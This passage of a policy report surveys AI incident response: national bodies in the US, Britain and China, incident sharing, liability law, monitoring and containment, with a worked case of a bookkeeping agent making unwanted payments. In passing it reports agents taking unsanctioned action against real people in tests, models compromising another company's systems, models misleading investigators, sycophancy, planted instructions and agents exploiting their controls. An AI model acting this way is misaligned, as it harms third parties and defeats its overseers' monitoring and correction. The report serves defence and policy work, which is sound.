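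Read across, each row has a weak spot that another row could cover. Governments have started to combine these bodies, with rather different results.

### The United States

The United States has many bodies involved in AI incident response and no obvious first point of contact. They include CISA, NIST's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA, which protects the government's most sensitive networks and has a Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA (2026) recommended the three agencies' October guidance particularly to people who defend national security systems, the military and the companies that supply it.

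NSA's press release announcing the guidance described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", but the guidance itself sets no such condition. A company deciding whether to report an incident might read only the press release and wrongly conclude that incidents without such impacts don't count.

A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is above the agencies. Its charter, adopted on 15 October 2026, gave it 120 days, until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, has the job of building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case was the Anthropic model that filed visa applications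 during a test. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

That is strong language for a body whose first meeting, according to a White House account, did not discuss any new laws or rules. It did agree to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Companies may well cooperate anyway, since few want to annoy the White House. But a task force with a 120-day deadline is a poor substitute for a permanent team with a duty officer, and it is unclear from Stan's account who will act on an early warning. Developers may also have to report to California and New York, which have passed their own incident-reporting laws.

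CISA would be the natural body to respond, at least when an incident threatens infrastructure, but it is poorly placed to do so. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Trump administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, and that a White House budget proposal would cut another $700 million. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (May 2026) reports that former officials and industry leaders fear CISA can no longer help banks and utilities prepare for attacks that use AI. The NSA has escaped the deepest cuts, although the Brennan Center says it lost leaders in a political purge. As a result, responsibility for AI incidents seems to be shifting from a civilian agency towards intelligence and defence officials, who have money and expertise but whom ordinary businesses, and even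 hospitals, are less likely to know how to contact.

### Britain

On 12 October 2026 the British government announced that its cyber agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, and its AI institute, AISI, were jointly working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says this is because a major incident of this kind could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and dealing with it will take new expertise.

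The pairing makes sense because the cyber centre knows the organisations that are likely to be hit and AISI knows the models. Ministers also promised to look at how organisations could identify and report near-misses, and to consider stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including for cases where autonomous systems evade human oversight. Two pilot projects had already used advanced AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, but this was defensive work on the government's own computers and is little evidence of how well Britain would handle an incident involving someone else's AI agent.

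Much of the announcement consists of things the government will explore, and neither of the two bodies is a regulator. Five weeks later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out the consequences in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The ten gaps they identified included the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

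The committee also noted that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A power to halt deployment in Britain would be worth having, but British responders would still need the cooperation of the company or a foreign government to get logs held abroad.

### China

China has included AI in its general emergency system. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as subjects for mass monitoring and prevention. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should build systems for early risk warning and emergency response in AI.

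As Zhang and colleagues explain, the detail comes from TC260, a national committee for technical standards. It works with CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, and the two published a general framework for AI safety together. In September 2025 TC260 issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. These sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated, real-time monitoring of what goes into a model and what comes out. They follow the four phases that Chinese law uses for floods and epidemics:

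- **Prevention and preparedness**, before anything has gone wrong.
- **Monitoring and early warning**, to catch an emergency as soon as possible.
- **Response and rescue**, while it is under way.
- **Recovery and reconstruction**, when companies should also assess how well they responded.

China also has a regulator with real powers at the point of release. Since August 2023, providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models with the authorities and pass a security assessment. On paper, China links testing, monitoring and emergency response more closely than the United States or Britain does.

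China's security assessment checks, among other things, that a model upholds "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues judge that the existing measures deal mainly with content and ordinary security, and much less with catastrophes. They want regulators to require tests for dangerous abilities, with safety measures agreed in advance for each level of ability. TC260's framework discusses loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but it is not binding. China's disaster officials have decades of practice with earthquakes, but listing AI incidents beside earthquakes does not prove that anyone has rehearsed the response to an AI incident.

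Gaps of this sort are common. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August. Most had the relevant institutions, but fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. Emergency response and cross-border exercises were among the most evident gaps. This suggests that it is easier to set up an institution than to get people to report to it, although some countries may have confidential arrangements that the survey missed.

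### Does AI need its own response body?

*Position* (2024), a paper on reporting AI security incidents, argues that methods taken from cybersecurity are "doomed to fail", as are methods designed for AI problems outside security. Its reasons are that companies want to protect the intellectual property in their models and data, that it is often unclear who should take ownership of a vulnerability, and that nobody has settled what a report must contain for others to learn from it. The paper asks for new approaches to reporting rather than a new institution, but the same reasons could also support creating a separate body.

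They can also point to failures that have no attacker. When In-Q-Tel analysed 169 AI incidents in 2021, the unintentional kinds included unauthorised decisions, discrimination, and data drift, where a model gets worse because real-world conditions no longer match its training data. A team that starts by asking how an intruder got in will make little progress on these failures.

Many AI failures cannot be fixed with a patch. A software flaw usually sits in particular lines of code, which the vendor can rewrite and send to customers. GPT-4o's flattery did not come from particular lines of code, so OpenAI had to go back to an older version. Japan's AI Safety Institute similarly warns that patching and fixed procedures are not enough for systems whose behaviour changes in use.

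People who already run response teams take the other side. Touhill thinks that AI systems have much more in common with ordinary software than not, and that the main difference is scale. This view is to be expected from the leaders of a CERT, but there is some evidence for it, because many of the flaws reported to them are in the ordinary software around a model, where the old methods work. AISIRT is a kind of compromise, a specialist team that shares CERT's reporting form, its contacts and now its platform for handling flaws. If VINCE handles the reports from FLARE-AI well, the prediction in *Position* will look too pessimistic, but it is too early to tell.

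A new body would also enter a crowded field. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes developers with several inboxes for different kinds of report, and organisations that collect different information and classify harms in incompatible ways. Even experienced researchers often do not know where to report a flaw, and many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. The US government's AI Action Plan has already called for an AI-ISAC, a membership body for exchanging information about threats. Another institution with a similar name might add to the confusion more than it improves incident response.

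A new body would have to recruit from the small group of people who understand both AI models and emergencies, and developers can outbid it for most of them. The number of such people in the US government has been shrinking. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary published in late October, calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once as part of any collective action on AI. A wider review of US cyber policy, which Lawfare discussed with its lead author, Admiral Montgomery, found that the country's ability to protect itself from cyber threats was "stalling" and in some areas slipping. The government has lost contacts as well as staff, since the administration has closed a council through which government and infrastructure companies worked together.

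These cuts are a problem both for proposals to leave AI to the existing agencies and for proposals to create a new one. An agency that has lost a third of its staff may struggle to take on a new duty, and the same government might treat a new agency no better. Reversing the cuts would probably do more for incident response than any reorganisation.

On balance, the case for building on existing teams is stronger, at least for taking in reports and coordinating repairs. CERT's contacts took 35 years to build, and already knowing whom to call matters a great deal in an emergency. But the critics are right about failures without an attacker. These now go mostly to the developer, and in many countries no outside team has a clear duty to take them on or to check what the developer did. A government could close much of this gap without creating a new institution. It could tell an existing team to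 accept reports of serious AI malfunctions, whether or not anyone has broken in, and give that team enough AI specialists to understand them.

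## Gathering and sharing information about incidents

A response team that accepts reports of AI malfunctions has to turn them into warnings that others can use. One firm's report rarely contains enough information for this, so the team has to check it, compare it with other firms' reports, and get missing facts from people who may be reluctant to share them.

### From a report to an alert

Suppose the furniture importer's bookkeeper fills in a national response team's web form on Monday morning. The duty officer immediately asks whether the agent can still reach the bank account. The officer then confirms that the report came from the importer and asks for evidence, including the bank statement, the instructions the importer gave the agent, and the agent's logs. The logs may be on the vendor's computers, and the vendor may delete them after a few weeks, so the importer should ask for a copy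 that day. The agent's own explanation of the payments is a poor substitute for the logs. Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem.

Next, the officer has to classify the report. Nobody knows yet whether a criminal planted an instruction in an invoice, so it is better to enter the cause as unknown and correct it later. If the form forces a choice between "attack" and "malfunction", officers will guess. The officer can already record the agent's vendor and version, the underlying model, the tools the agent had and what the importer allowed it to do. An analyst will struggle to match an entry that reads only "AI bookkeeping assistant" with other incidents.

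An analyst then searches earlier reports and finds two that look similar. A dental supplier's agent, from the same vendor, paid an old invoice twice. A builders' merchant's agent, from another vendor but built on the same model, changed a supplier's bank details. The similarities may be coincidence, since thousands of firms use such agents and some will have odd payments in any given week. But if the vendor confirms that it updated its agent on the Friday, the first match is much less likely to be a coincidence.

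The team now has to decide whether to send an alert. More firms may lose money if it waits until it is certain, but if it sends an alert that turns out to be wrong, people will switch off harmless software and take the next alert less seriously. A reasonable compromise is to send an alert early, state that the cause is unconfirmed, ask firms to check all payments since Friday, and suggest that a person approve new ones. Some of those firms will find payments they had missed, and their reports will help the team work out the cause.

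### The CISA playbook

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) describes a similar process. After a partner shares information, CISA sorts it by urgency, analyses it, adds what others know and publishes the result. Analysts exchange more information as needed. The partners are members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA works with companies and other governments. According to CISA, about 150 AI specialists helped shape the playbook in two exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI.

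CISA's JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook asks partners to voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Useful details about an incident include how someone noticed it, which systems and models it affected, what traces the attacker left, what damage followed and what the victim has done so far. CISA also encourages partners to share suspicious activity before anyone has confirmed an incident. It recommends that partners report through its encrypted web form and also email their contact at the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC).

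Whoever shares the information can limit its spread with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains and response teams use around the world:

- **RED** is for the individual recipients only.
- **AMBER+STRICT** lets recipients tell colleagues in their own organisation who need to know.
- **AMBER** also lets them tell clients who need to know.
- **GREEN** lets them tell their wider professional community, but not the public.
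- **CLEAR** sets no limit. The playbook itself has this label.

If the importer marks its report RED, the duty officer cannot share it with an analyst in the same office or use it to warn the dental supplier. Teams usually deal with this by agreeing on a second version with the victim's identifying details removed. That takes time, and in a small trade people may still guess the name. The labels also depend on trust. A recipient who ignores one may lose access to future reports, but a label alone will not stop a court from demanding the document.

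### Where the information comes from

The best-known public collections rely on the press. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts links to published reports from anyone, and its editors decide whether each describes a new incident or one already listed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news stories about AI incidents and hazards. The monitor can cover far more stories, but human editors are better at recognising when two differently worded articles describe the same event.

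Both collections are public, so readers can check an entry against the articles behind it. But the collections miss most incidents that journalists don't hear about or don't find interesting. For example, 31 mistaken payments by a furniture importer are unlikely to make the news. Press reports also tend to lack details an analyst needs, such as which version of a model was running.

Confidential schemes can collect those details. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started an AI incident-sharing scheme in 2024 that removes identifying details from reports before passing them to participants. ISACs (information sharing and analysis centers) do similar work for companies in a sector, such as banks or hospitals. The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information with one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying model capabilities.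 As with AISIRT's embargoed cases, outsiders cannot check the reports or tell how many there are. A small firm that belongs to none of these groups may not receive their warnings.

Developers can monitor how people use the models they host, so they can see things that nobody else can. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its monitoring had detected an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model to do most of the work, with people supervising. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, takes this as evidence that AI companies and governments need to share information. The argument is sound, since a victim could have investigated the break-in thoroughly without learning that an AI model did most of the work. But a developer's disclosures cover only what it noticed and chose to publish.

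Testers know how many times they ran a test, a figure that all these sources lack. AISI's *Incident Report* gives an example from its own cyber tests. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, or about 8%. A press collection would probably list this as one incident, with no way to calculate a rate. The 8% rate is still a poor guide to ordinary use, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters.

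### Why counts mislead

It is tempting to treat a rising number of reports as a sign that AI is becoming more dangerous. The number of reports depends on four things:

reports = tasks × failure rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting

Suppose agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks and fail in 1 of every 10,000, which makes 100 failures. If people notice 20% of the failures and report half of those, the response team receives 10 reports. The table shows how the number of reports varies with the other conditions.

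| | Tasks | Failures | Chance of detection | Chance of reporting | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| Better monitoring | 1,000,000 | 100 | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| Twice as much use | 2,000,000 | 200 | 20% | 50% | 20 |
| Safer agents and better monitoring | 1,000,000 | 50 | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Fear of lawsuits | 1,000,000 | 100 | 20% | 10% | 2 |

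Better monitoring can double the number of incident reports even when AI agents are no more dangerous than before. If developers halve the failure rate at the same time, the number of reports doesn't change, and a minister who looks only at the total will think the money was wasted. Companies that are afraid to report failures submit the fewest reports, even though their agents fail as often as before.

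The formula also can't be used to work out the number of failures from the number of reports alone. Ten reports could come from 10 failures that people always notice and report, or from 1,000 failures of which people notice 5% and report a fifth of those. The formula also assumes that each report describes a different real failure, but some reports are false alarms, and a famous failure may produce dozens of reports.

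In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models compromised another company's systems during a security evaluation, developers searched for similar events and, according to Matias and Zhang, quickly found some that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Three of the four Anthropic cases were found this way, and the earliest of the four dated from January. Like better monitoring, these searches increased the number of known incidents, so a plot of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden burst of failures that was partly due to the searches.

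A response team can correct for some of this. It can ask companies for the number of tasks as well as the number of failures, and it can record when a company changed its monitoring. It can also plant a known number of harmless test failures and count how many of them people notice. Companies may refuse to disclose their usage because it is commercially sensitive, but even a rough figure would make their reports much more informative.

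### Estimating the incidents nobody listed

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose that one database lists 60 incidents from a given year, another lists 40, and 12 appear in both. The first database therefore contains 12 of the second one's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it contains the same share of all incidents, its 60 entries are 30% of the total, so the total is

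60 ÷ 0.30 = (60 × 40) ÷ 12 = 200

The two databases together list 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so 112 are in neither.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. That is a poor assumption for two lists based on press reports, since both are likely to favour famous cases. Suppose the year had 40 famous incidents and 400 obscure ones. Each database catches 20 of the famous ones, with 10 in common. The first also catches 10% of the obscure ones (40) and the second 5% (20), with about 2 in common. The lists again have 60 and 40 entries, with 12 in common, so the formula again gives 200, but the true total is 440.

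Other pairs of lists can make the estimate too high instead. A confidential scheme may attract the incidents that companies have kept out of the newspapers, so it will share few entries with a press database. Removing names also makes it harder to spot that two entries describe the same event. If an analyst recognised only 9 of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 200 to about 267.

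For two press collections, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum, provided the analyst has matched the entries correctly. A minimum is still useful, because a government can learn from it that the 88 listed incidents are well short of the total.

### The plan for an AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security was to lead it, working with NIST's AI centre and the national cyber director's office. A separate, private organisation also uses the name AI-ISAC.

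Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) normally serve an industry. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an AI ISAC would be the first to serve a technology, on the view that AI security affects every sector. AI companies would probably use it to exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then quickly warn businesses and infrastructure operators.

Six months later, the centre was still under discussion. On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, the head of cybersecurity at CISA, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" was circulating within government, with several options and no timeline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had and to balance government and industry leadership. Andersen also hoped to design the centre well enough that industry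 would not feel the need to build a parallel group later. There has been no public sign since then that the centre has opened.

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's ISAC, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should drop the idea of a separate ISAC for AI. It says AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing. Existing centres already discuss AI threats with their members and exchange information with one another through a national council. They know their sectors, so they can turn a general warning into advice that suits a hospital or a power company. The government can already send them any information it has about AI threats.

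IT-ISAC would lose some of its role to a new centre, so its opposition is unsurprising. Still, its point about sending information today is hard to rebut, particularly since the government has spent so long on a memo. Its comparison with phishing is weaker. The comparison works for attackers who use AI against a bank, which the banks' ISAC can handle, but less well for a flaw in a model that banks, hospitals and furniture importers all use, because the developer holds the key facts and no single sector's centre is entitled to them. IT-ISAC also writes almost entirely about adversaries. A centre for AI threats might do the same, and then neither might cover the importer's runaway agent.

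A small desk that collects information from developers and passes it to the existing ISACs would probably achieve most of the plan's aims. It would need technical staff whom developers trust, but no new membership lists. Hospital staff, for example, would still get warnings from people they already know.

The government has also started Gold Eagle, a group with some of the same participants. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes an arrangement from July 2026 through which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities that advanced AI has found. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive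 data. Gold Eagle deals with software flaws rather than incidents, so it is separate from the promised AI-ISAC, but the same few security staff at each developer may have to serve both.

CISA's role is uncertain. It is taking part in Gold Eagle, and its parent department is supposed to lead the AI-ISAC, but Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency has been missing from public discussions of the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA already receives the reports, so it would be odd to leave it out of a new sharing body.

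### Legal protection for sharing

A company that shares details of an incident takes a legal risk. A customer might use them in a lawsuit, a regulator might open an investigation, and competitors who share information with each other might worry about antitrust law. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called "CISA 2015", and easily confused with the agency CISA) reduces the risk. It lets companies share information about cyber threats and defences with one another and with the government, and protects them from liability for doing so.

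Congress has kept the law going with short extensions, but it has still lapsed several times in two years. The latest extension runs out on 11 December 2026. Thirty-five groups from banking, utilities and other industries want the protection to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The Trump administration also wants a renewal of several years. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would briefly extend the law again (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). The Senate committee will have a new chair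 in 2027, which may make a longer renewal easier.

Companies have also lost legal protection for group discussions of incidents. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security set up a council called ANCHOR-CI to replace one the administration had closed. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that the old council protected participants from liability, so executives could discuss incidents together without antitrust or regulatory trouble. The new council's charter doesn't include this protection. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, says the government must deal with the legal exposure that stops companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

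At a meeting on 12 November, the White House task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The task force adopted no rule and created no new protection.

Nearly everyone who warns that sharing will suffer would benefit from the law's protection, so their claim deserves some caution. If ISACs published how many reports they received before, during and after each of the law's repeated lapses, Congress could see how much the law matters. The claim is still plausible, because a lawyer who advises a company not to share information will rarely be blamed if others go unwarned.

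The opposite worry is that legal protection could shelter careless companies. This is a good reason to protect the act of sharing and leave liability for the incident itself alone. If the agent's vendor tells a response team about the fault, the importer should still be able to sue the vendor over the lost money. (Compulsory reports have liability rules of their own.)

The 2015 act also has a gap on AI. It covers sharing information for cybersecurity purposes, but the runaway agent may have involved no attack or security flaw. Even if Congress renewed the act until 2035, the vendor's lawyers could still be unsure whether it protects a report about the 31 payments. Amending the act to expressly cover serious AI malfunctions would help more in such cases than extending it unchanged.

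### Smaller and open models

Most information-sharing arrangements involve the developers of the most advanced models. If the vendor of the importer's agent had instead downloaded a small open-weight model, adapted it for bookkeeping and run it on its own computers, the model's developer might never have learned that anything had gone wrong.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it, and that standard evaluations often miss this. By July 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models. No developer or testing institute could monitor them all, so user reports may be the only sign that one has a dangerous fault.

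Matias and Zhang argue for collecting these reports in their response to New York's RAISE Act, which defines the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting it works in are a better guide to risk. The importer's case supports their argument, because a model that was cheap to train but can log in to the bank can lose more money than a far more capable one that can only chat. Many of the hundreds of thousands of agent tools available by early 2026 were for finance and business. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Although this was a demonstration, it is a good reason not to limit reporting to the largest models.

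A team with a few analysts could be overwhelmed by complaints about minor errors, such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours for a shop. A cut-off based on training cost is easier to apply than one based on autonomy, which somebody has to judge. To manage the load, the team could ask at intake what the system was able to do. It could send reports about systems that can move money, run code or control equipment to an analyst, and only count the rest until a pattern appeared.

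Companies along the whole supply chain would also have to report, as Matias and Zhang recommend, since each knows only part of what happened. There is no common standard for such reports yet, so the team might mistake the vendor's and the importer's reports of one incident for two separate incidents. Matias and Zhang want standards for reporting incidents and analysing them afterwards, as well as systems that make reporting cheaper. They also want strong rules for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest, which would matter here because the vendor has a reason to blame the importer's settings, and the importer to blame the agent.

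## Containing an incident while it is under way

An alert may help other firms find their own bad payments, but someone still has to stop the agent making them, and almost every way of doing so interrupts legitimate work.

### The response cycle

The standard American reference for response teams is a NIST publication called SP 800-61. Its older version described four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, rebuilt the cycle around the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. NIST (2025) finalised this third revision, SP 800-61r3, in April of that year. The functions are:

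- **Govern**: decide who is responsible and how much risk to accept.
- **Identify**: know which systems the organisation has and where they are weak.
- **Protect**: limit what can go wrong.
- **Detect**: notice that something has gone wrong.
- **Respond**: contain the damage, analyse it and tell those who need to know.
- **Recover**: restore normal work.

NIST wants incident response to be part of an organisation's everyday operations, and the importer's case shows why. Whoever gave the agent its login months earlier determined how much money it could send that Friday night. That person probably worked in accounts and did not think of granting the login as a security decision.

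In an abstract for NIST's May workshop (NIST, 2026), Robert Saul called the older incident response cycle proven but said every phase needs rethinking when a model or an agent is under attack. Saul runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with incidents. A fault in an agent is hard to reproduce and patch. The evidence is scattered across prompts, logs and tool calls (the agent's requests to other software), and several companies may hold parts of it.

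NIST seems to agree that the 2025 text of SP 800-61 needs more work. Its November 2026 bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, lists another update among the next tasks, only 19 months after the last one.

### The ten key practices

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA adapts this cycle for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and the agencies say that companies deploying such agents may find it useful too. The guidance merges Govern, Identify and Protect into one preparation stage and adds a reporting stage.

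| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| **Prepare** | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| **Detect** | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| **Respond** | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity |
| **Recover** | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
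| **Report** | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly |

Much of the advice on preparation applies ordinary security practice to AI agents. An agent should have access only to what its task requires, and any network traffic it needs should go through a monitored gateway. If the importer had given its agent read-only access to the accounts, there would have been no payments to stop. The agencies go further than usual by telling organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. They also recommend a written policy that sets out the response to each foreseeable scenario, with software to enforce it, so that staff don't have to improvise during an incident.

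The agencies recommend that organisations score the severity of control incidents and near-misses, but list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, developers may rate similar incidents differently.

Plans of this kind are inexpensive, and experts rate them well for cost-effectiveness. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of work on AI security. Response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Four of the paper's authors declared business interests in some of its recommendations, mostly those on testing and the oversight of agents. The ranking records opinions, and nobody has yet measured how much damage a playbook prevents.

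Conventional alarms look for intruders or malicious programs. A runaway agent has a valid login and may take a series of steps that each look normal, so detecting it requires checking whether the whole sequence fits the task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one way to do this. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's reasoning and tool use over the whole run. OpenAI says this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

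That is a heavy burden for a developer, and a small vendor may decide not to take it on. The monitors can also break or miss things, which is presumably why the agencies made maintaining them a separate practice.

Responders may be unable to make an agent repeat what it did, so they need a record of the original event that includes the exact version of the model, its instructions, the documents it read, and every tool call and reply. Containment can destroy this record. The agencies recommend using single-use infrastructure where possible, which means computers set up for one job and then discarded. This prevents an agent from leaving anything behind, but the evidence disappears with the machine unless somebody has arranged to copy the logs elsewhere first.

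**Recover.** After an ordinary break-in, a company can install the patch, restore a clean backup and reopen. A team that has retrained a model or rewritten its instructions can only test whether the fault has become rarer. If an agent misbehaved in one task in 10,000, its operators would need 30,000 clean, independent runs, by the rule of three, for good evidence that the rate had fallen below that. Few companies will stay shut that long. It is more realistic to assume that the fault may remain and to reduce the harm the agent can do if it recurs, as the seventh practice recommends.

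The last three practices cover reporting to victims, governments and the public, who each need different information at different times. Reporting still matters during containment, because a victim who hears early can protect its own systems while the developer works on the agent.

### Containment measures and who can order them

Responders have a fairly short list of ways to stop an AI system from doing more damage.

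| Measure | Who can order it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspend an account** | The company that hosts the model | An innocent customer may lose access; an attacker can open another account |
| **Revoke the agent's logins** | The organisation that granted them | The agent's useful work stops too |
| **Remove a tool** | The organisation that runs the agent, or the vendor for all its customers | Users lose a feature |
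| **Isolate a machine** | Whoever runs the machine or its network | Other work on the machine stops |
| **Return to an earlier model** | The developer, or a vendor that can choose its version | Old faults come back, and products built on the new version may break |
| **Withdraw the service** | The developer or vendor; in the EU, the Commission can require it | Every customer loses the service |

Some of these measures work whatever the cause. If the importer revokes the agent's access to the bank, the payments stop, whether the agent was malfunctioning or following an instruction that a criminal had planted. Returning to an earlier model helps only if the new model was at fault, and the old one might obey the same planted instruction. It therefore makes sense to revoke the agent's access first and decide whether to change the model after somebody has looked at the logs.

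Even revoking an agent's access can be difficult, since it may hold several logins and keys and may have passed some of its authority to other programs. In slides for the NIST workshop, Saul (2026) advises organisations to list all of these in advance and to draw up a decision tree for containment, which records what they can isolate without breaking their main business and the consequences of doing nothing. For the importer, isolation would cause little disruption, because the bookkeeper can match invoices by hand for a week.

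A power company has less freedom. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, point out that operators have to keep services running, often with old equipment and models that a vendor controls. They describe a hypothetical case in which an AI assistant at an electricity grid recommends an unsafe switching action because an attacker has tampered with its sources. Other tools reuse the bad information, and it is unclear whether the vendor or the grid operator should respond. The assistant is easy to switch off, but operators may by then depend on it to understand what the grid is doing. Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting an assistant's permissions and connections from the start, requiring human approval for risky steps, and having a way to return to an earlier state.

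Suspending access to an AI system causes the least disruption when few people use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company gave some staff access to a model built for very long tasks, saw failures that its tests had missed, and suspended access. It used those failures to build new tests and better monitoring, then restored limited access. No customers were waiting, so the company could take its time. A vendor with thousands of bookkeeping clients would be under much more pressure to restore the service before it understood the fault.

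Organisations that have the technical means to stop an agent still need to decide who may use them. The importer's bookkeeper could revoke the login but may fear being blamed if suppliers go unpaid. The vendor's night engineer may need a manager's approval to disable a tool for every client. Organisations can settle this beforehand by naming a person on each shift who may stop a system without asking, and by promising not to punish reasonable false alarms. This is harder to settle between companies. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework aligned with SP 800-61r3, covers the responsibilities of providers and consumers as a separate topic, and NIST still lists the division of work between developers, deployers and users as something to clarify.

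### Models that anyone can download

A developer cannot use most of these measures once it has published a model's weights, because it cannot recall or switch off other people's copies and usually has no list of who holds them. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and criminals who prefer the old version will keep using it.

Other organisations can still help contain the incident. A site that hosts the weights can remove them, which slows new downloads, and a cloud company can cut off a customer who is using a copy for attacks. Banks can block payments, and network operators can block traffic. Each of these measures deals with a particular copy or victim, and none amounts to a recall, because anyone with a copy can share it again.

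### What a delay costs

Suppose that a company runs 200 agents, and that each takes 3 actions a minute on outside systems, such as sending a message or changing a record. Together they take 200 × 3 = 600 actions a minute, or 10 a second. If they all begin to misbehave at once, the number of unwanted actions is

agents × actions per minute × minutes until they stop

| Time until they stop | Unwanted actions |
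|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 350 |
| 12 minutes | 7,200 |
| 30 minutes | 18,000 |
| 1 hour | 36,000 |
| 2.5 hours | 90,000 |

The number of actions is only a rough guide to the harm. The first action might delete a company's backups, while the next 10,000 only fill someone's inbox. But each action may need checking afterwards, and if a clerk takes two minutes over each, reviewing one hour's 36,000 actions would take 1,200 hours.

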